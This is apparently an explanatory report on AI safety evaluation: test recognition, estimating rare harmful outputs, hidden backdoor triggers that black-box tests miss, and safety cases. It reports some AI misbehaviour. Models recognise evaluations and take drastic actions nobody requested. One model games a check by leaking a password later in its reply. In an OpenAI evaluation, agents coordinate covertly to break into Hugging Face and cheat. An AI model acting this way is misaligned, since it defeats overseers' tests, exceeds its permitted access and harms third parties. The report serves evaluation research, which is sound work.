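The first column measures how easy the tests are to recognise, not whether the model thought about being tested. The detector identified every SWE-Bench case as a test, but GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment evaluation in its reasoning. The 26.80% average is misleading because the rate varied widely across the 15 tests. It was 43.68% in one, about sabotaging safety work, and zero in eight others.

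Replay avoids most of the clues because real people wrote the messages. Replay is harder to use with agents, whose tools may depend on files and websites that have since changed. In a test on programming work by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools. When a second model was asked to choose which of two recordings was real, it picked the imitation 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitator the original conversation, a copy of the code and other aids, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

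Auditing tools can also make their scenarios more realistic. Anthropic rewrote Petri's seeds and added a filter that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. According to Anthropic, Dish, an add-on to Petri 3.0, goes further by using the instructions and software that surround the model in real use.

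These improvements are easier to measure than their effect on safety results. Petri's figure counts only cases where the model said it was being tested, and Anthropic has no firm evidence on how much unspoken recognition fell. The changes also led several models to take fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. When Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found that the opportunities to misbehave had become less obvious and some models had missed them, so the drop may not reflect better behaviour.

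## Rare catastrophic failures and the limits of testing

An error rate counts every failure equally, but a chatbot that gets a date wrong does far less harm than one that helps somebody make a weapon. A system's worst failures can cause most of its harm and still be too rare to appear in a test.

### Weighting failures by severity

Suppose that group g makes up a share w_g of all cases, the system fails on a share e_g of them, and each failure causes an average harm of s_g. The expected harm per case is

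H = Σ w_g e_g s_g

This sum adds severity to the weighted sum for the average error rate. The table applies it to a hypothetical system that makes frequent minor errors and very rare catastrophic ones.

| | Minor errors | Catastrophic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per case | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Cost of each error | $10 | $1 million |
| Expected cost per case | 1 cent | 10 cents |
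| Share of all errors | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| Share of expected cost | 9% | 91% |

Halving the catastrophic errors would reduce the expected harm by 45% but leave the average error rate almost unchanged, while halving the minor errors would halve the error rate but reduce the harm by less than 5%.

A test of 100,000 cases has a 99% chance of containing no catastrophic error. The evaluator would then measure a cost of about 1 cent per case, an eleventh of the true cost. If the test did contain one, the measured cost would be about $10 per case, roughly 90 times the true cost.

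The result also depends on the estimate of severity, which may be little more than a guess. If a catastrophic error cost $100,000 instead of $1 million, the two kinds of error would contribute equally to expected harm. Expected harm treats a million losses of $1 as equivalent to one loss of $1 million. Many people would reject that equivalence when the large loss is a death or is irreversible. Regulators of dangerous technology therefore often set a maximum probability for the worst outcomes.

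### How much testing proof would take

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that critical software is often required to be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the argument grew out of requirements that some safety-critical systems have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 340 years.

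A related calculation shows how little a clean record promises about the future. Suppose that an evaluator initially considers every failure rate equally plausible, and the system then runs for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. For a 99% chance of getting through a given period, the evaluator would need a failure-free record 99 times as long as that period.

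In 1993, NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli similarly argued that testing was impractical for software whose required probability of failure was between one in 10 million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. They said this was true whether evaluators looked only at a program's inputs and outputs or also modelled its internal structure.

#### Miles without a death

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. If R is the probability of driving a mile without a failure and C is the required confidence, the number of failure-free miles needed is

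n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is no higher, its developer must drive it ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891), or about 275 million miles, without a death. The table gives the corresponding figures for less serious events. The times are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

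| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 9 weeks |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 4 weeks |

A developer can therefore compare crash rates long before it can compare death rates. One death during the test would raise the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

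The usual objection is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and examines how much driving adds to the confidence they already have. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a car is ten times safer than a human driver, but sees a 10% chance that a design flaw makes it ten times more dangerous. After 30 million miles without a death, the chance of the flaw falls to 0.4%. If the flaw would make the car twice as dangerous as a human driver, the same miles reduce its chance only to 5.6%. A modest amount of driving can nearly rule out a very dangerous car but not a moderately dangerous one, and the results depend heavily on the initial 90% estimate.

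Thomas (2016) adds in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the calculation holds only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. For example, 275 million miles driven in sunshine would provide little evidence of a fleet's safety in snow.

Language models are easier to test in bulk than cars. If a short reply costs a tenth of a cent, 3 billion test replies cost $3 million, which a large developer could afford. The harder problems are finding a grader that makes almost no mistakes and 3 billion prompts that resemble what users will write.

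### Estimating probabilities too small to observe

Evaluators can sometimes estimate a very low failure rate with far fewer tests. Importance sampling makes dangerous inputs more common in the test and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability of input x in real use and q(x) is its probability in the test, then

P(failure) = E_q[(p(x) / q(x)) × F(x)]

Here F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise, and E_q is the average over test inputs. Suppose a system fails only under a condition that occurs once in a million cases, and fails in 30% of those cases. An evaluator runs 1,000 tests and includes this condition in half of them. Each of those 500 tests gets a weight of 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002. If 150 of them fail, the estimated failure rate is 150 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or three failures in 10 million. Random sampling would need about 590 million cases to be equally precise.

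The hypothetical agency's targeted sample of old photos worked the same way. In both examples, the evaluator already knew which condition was dangerous and how common it was. If the test can never sample an input on which the system fails, the correction cannot account for that failure.

#### Rare words from small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on a problem with known answers. They fed random text to three small language models and estimated how often each would choose a particular token next. They measured the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running about 4.3 billion samples. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so random sampling would probably not produce the token even once.

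Two methods used importance sampling, searching for text that made the chosen token more likely and then reweighting the results. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, split the model's internal activations (the numbers it calculates while processing text) into two parts and recombined parts from different samples. This turned 65,000 samples into over 4 billion artificial ones, but it assumed the two parts were independent.

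Importance sampling was the most accurate, and both approaches did better than random sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to study activations. A search for examples would fail on a program containing a scrambling function so complex that nobody could find an input that produces a given output, but the output's probability would be easy to calculate by treating the function as random.

The experiment only loosely resembles a catastrophic failure in a chatbot. It used artificial text and models with at most four layers, and the rare events were single tokens, which a developer could simply block. Even the "true" probabilities are rough for the rarest tokens, because 4.3 billion samples contain only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event.

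#### Splitting a rare event into stages

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and data to test another method, multilevel splitting. It needs a score s that measures how close the model is to the rare event. For this problem, the score is the gap between the model's preference for the chosen token and its preference for the best alternative. If the event occurs when s reaches L_K, and L_1, L_2 and so on are lower levels on the way, then

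P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L_1) × P(s ≥ L_2 | s ≥ L_1) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1))

The software starts with a population of activations and sets the first level so that only some of them reach it. It discards the rest, copies the survivors and changes the copies slightly, rejecting any change that takes a copy back below the level. Then it sets a higher level and repeats. With 1,000 activations per stage and one in ten kept, about 100 survive each time, and nine such stages give an estimate of one in a billion. Errors multiply across stages, so if every stage's estimate is 10% too high, the final estimate is about 2.4 times the true value.

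Parulekar and Liu found that their method usually came closer to the true values than quadratic logit decomposition, which tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The importance sampling methods often found no examples and returned zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice. This adjustment may partly explain why importance sampling did better in their earlier study.

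The best method also depends on which mistakes matter more. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, quadratic logit decomposition performed best because its estimates were too high. An evaluator deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer that method.

#### Asking a chatbot the same thing 10,000 times

Most chatbots choose words partly at random, so a chatbot that usually refuses a harmful request can occasionally give a harmful answer to it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. For each request, the table compares one reply generated with the randomness switched off to 10,000 generated with it on.

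| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one try | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge classified replies as harmful or harmless, and repeated sampling makes it more likely to misclassify at least one. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge makes this mistake less often, at least on Olmo's replies.

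To avoid generating 10,000 replies every time, the researchers altered each model's activations to make harmful replies more likely, then corrected for the change with importance sampling. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on a model they can reach only over the internet.

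Rewording a request without changing its meaning often changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. In one case, it rose from about one in 8 million to 28% for the worst of 25 rewordings. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a very poor guide to what users will encounter.

### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast failures from a test in which none occurs. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour, which can be above zero even if the model never does so in the test. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), that rises with p. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, they assume that for the highest scores

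log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. One query in n should then score above −(log n + b) / a.

In the example below, the evaluator measures the first two rows and forecasts the others. Under the formula, each hundredfold increase in the number of queries halves the number of zeros in the odds, so 1 in 100 million becomes 1 in 10,000.

| Queries | Failure probability of the riskiest query | |
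|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 queries would probably contain no failures, but the forecast is that at least one of 10 million users will write a query that fails one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, mainly with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

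The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but may differ greatly from the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment based on judgments of sampled replies, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

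#### Eleven forecasts that were too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user messages labelled as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Random noise usually makes these forecasts too high, so the result suggests that the line used to make them was wrong. The evidence is weaker than eleven separate tests would provide, because all the models received messages from the same collection.

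They describe two ways the line can fail. The highest scores may rise faster than a straight line, or the test may lack a rare kind of input that people use after release. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks designed by software. A test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts had a 94% chance of containing at least one.

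Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They trained models with at most 8 billion parameters so that the highest scores in a small test predicted the highest scores in a larger set. This reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold in the password experiment but only about threefold on the toxic messages, where they allowed the model to change much less. They also warn that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply than the test checks. They looked for this in 8,064 longer replies and found no leaks, compared with 388 before training.

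### When the unseen cases are different

All extrapolation assumes that the failures nobody has seen follow the pattern of the cases somebody has tested. Suppose that an evaluator's forecast is one failure in a billion cases, and that it is correct for every kind of case in the test. But one real case in a million involves a condition missing from the test, in which the system fails half the time. The true failure rate is

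0.000000001 + 0.000001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0000005

This is about 500 times the forecast, so a service with a billion cases a day would have about 500 failures a day instead of one. A random test of 100,000 cases has only a 10% chance of including the condition, and an evaluator would need about 6 million cases for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Measuring ordinary cases more precisely would make the evaluator more confident in the forecast without making it more accurate.

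Angell and colleagues also used a smaller set of requests to forecast the riskiest ones in a larger set, with good results. But their 7,725 requests were rewordings of only 309 originals, and they divided the rewordings between the two sets at random, so almost every request in the larger set had a reworded version in the smaller one. This is a fair test of forecasting across different wordings, but not of forecasting for a new kind of request.

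*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves a more general limit for tests that examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Suppose a model is unsafe only when a hidden trigger is present, and the trigger is rare in testing but common after release. If each of m test cases has probability ε of containing the trigger, the evaluator expects to see it mε times. When mε is 1, there is a 37% chance that no test case contains it, in which case the unsafe model gives the same results as a safe one and no statistical method can use those results to tell them apart.

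The paper also shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trigger can work like a secret key that no practical search would find. These worst cases do not establish that ordinary models contain such triggers, but they show that assurance against the worst case has to come partly from sources other than testing, such as system design, examination of the system's internals or monitoring after release.

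### Robotaxis and school buses

Waymo reports that its driverless taxis, which run in several US cities, have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The taxis also repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal in Texas.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a Waymo car failed to stop for a school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then checked its own recordings and reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, in a letter that NHTSA has published. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the violations came after Waymo had assured the district that new software would solve the problem.

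Waymo announced a software recall on 5 December to fix its cars' illegal passing of school buses but refused to suspend service in school districts, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). Waymo said that its November update had made the cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses and that it knew of no injuries, FOX 7 Austin reported in *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*.

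The district had counted 20 violations around the time of the recall. Education Week (2026) reported that the count had reached 23 by 23 January, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, opened its own inquiry. The rate of violations had probably fallen, although schools were closed for part of that period.

Crash statistics did not reveal the problem because none of the reported violations had led to an injury. Illegal passes are more frequent than crashes, so counting them can reveal the problem before anyone is hurt, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars met. If Waymo's cars met 50 stopped buses a week in Austin, 1.5 violations a week would be a failure rate of 3%, and if they met 500, it would be 0.3%.

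Waymo's comparison with human drivers may be correct. On 12 January, six vehicles, including a Waymo car, passed the same stopped bus, according to the NTSB. The Waymo car had sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt for guidance, and the worker wrongly answered "No". The car then drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out, so the system's human review failed along with its software.

The evidence came from outside the company, from cameras on the district's buses. The district had put them on all 519 buses in 2024 to catch drivers who passed illegally, School Transportation News reported. In a city without such cameras, the same failure pocket could have lasted much longer.

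### Failures that happen together

A mistake by a human driver affects one car, but a software fault can affect all 3,067 cars that run the same program. The average number of failures may be the same in both cases, but the shared fault makes it much more likely that many cars will fail on the same day.

Backup systems are also less useful when failures occur together. Suppose each of two safeguards fails once in 1,000 cases. If they fail independently, both fail in one case in a million. If the second fails in half the cases where the first does, both fail in one case in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. Butler and Finelli made a related point about running several versions of a program at once, citing experiments in which separately written versions could fail on the same inputs, so engineers could not simply multiply their failure rates. Two AI safeguards built on the same language model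 may share even more weaknesses.

An incident in July 2026 showed how strongly the failures of AI agents can depend on one another. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in a summary that about 1,200 agents had used the board, although each was supposed to work in isolation. Within four hours, agents had developed a way to cheat on the evaluation, and then spent days working on it together.

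Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 1% chance of joining an attack. If they act independently, about 12 will join, and 30 would be extremely unlikely. If they influence one another, hundreds may join in one run and none in most others, though the average is still 12. An evaluator who tested agents one at a time could measure the 1% correctly and miss the possibility that hundreds might join together. The agents at OpenAI could read one another's messages, so each agent's behaviour could influence the others.

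Correlation also weakens evidence from tests that go well. If the correlation between any two of n runs is ρ, they provide as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,200 runs are worth about ten. If none of them fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 26%, instead of the 0.25% that 1,200 independent runs would give. An evaluator can get more information by varying the model, the task and the environment than by repeating the same run.

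### Safety cases, staged release and incident reporting

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Safety engineers used safety cases long before AI developers did. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) argues that developers should provide direct evidence that a product is dependable, because following approved procedures does not prove that the procedures work.

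A safety case can combine test results with other evidence. For example, a developer might argue that a chatbot is unlikely to help with a major attack because few users would try, the model usually refuses, and a separate filter catches most of the remaining answers. The probability of a harmful answer reaching an attacker is then

P(attempt) × P(model complies | attempt) × P(filter misses | model complies)

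Writing out the argument shows a reviewer which assumptions matter. The last factor, for instance, must be the filter's miss rate on harmful answers the model produces, which may be much higher than its miss rate on harmful text in general.

The argument in a safety case can be wrong. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that its argument contains a serious mistake, and if it does, the true chance is one in 10,000. The overall chance is then about one in a million, 1,000 times the stated figure. Further testing of the filter would barely reduce this overall chance, but independent reviewers who look for the mistake could reduce it much more.

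*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes a framework for organising safety cases and reviews, but cautions that the framework cannot replace testing in the field where a system is used or continued learning after release.

#### Releasing a system gradually

A developer can release a system to a few users and expand access only if it works well. Kalra and Paddock recommend a similar approach for driverless cars. They expect uncertainty about safety to persist and call for regulations designed from the outset to change as the technology and the evidence develop.

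Staged release limits how many failures can occur before anyone notices, but it cannot rule them out. By the rule of three, a stage with no failures is consistent with up to three failures in a next stage of the same size, or 30 in one ten times as large. Smaller steps are safer but slower. Going from 1,000 uses to a billion takes six stages if each is ten times as large as the last, and 20 if each is twice as large.

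These calculations assume that later users resemble the early ones. Attackers may wait for a full release, and some uses may appear only once a system is widely available. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep measuring after release how close a model comes to failure, so that they can update the forecast as real queries change. This helps only if there are warning signs before a failure and the developer can act in time, and even a slow staged release is not enough if the first failure is catastrophic.

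#### Learning from incidents

Incident reports can reveal conditions that nobody thought to test, as the Austin recordings did. But they are poor evidence of how common a failure is, because many incidents go unreported. Kalra and Paddock cite a study suggesting that even road injuries, which police and hospitals routinely record, are under-reported by about 25%. AI failures that leave no visible injury are probably much easier to miss.

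A report is also less useful if nobody establishes the cause. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedy addressed the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

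One critic objected that OpenAI received credit for allowing the July investigation despite setting very restrictive terms. The critic wanted AI investigators to have the kind of access that the NTSB has after a transport accident, required by law if companies would not agree to it. Such access would let outsiders check a company's explanation against its records. It would also expose trade secrets and security weaknesses, so investigators would need rules about what they could publish.
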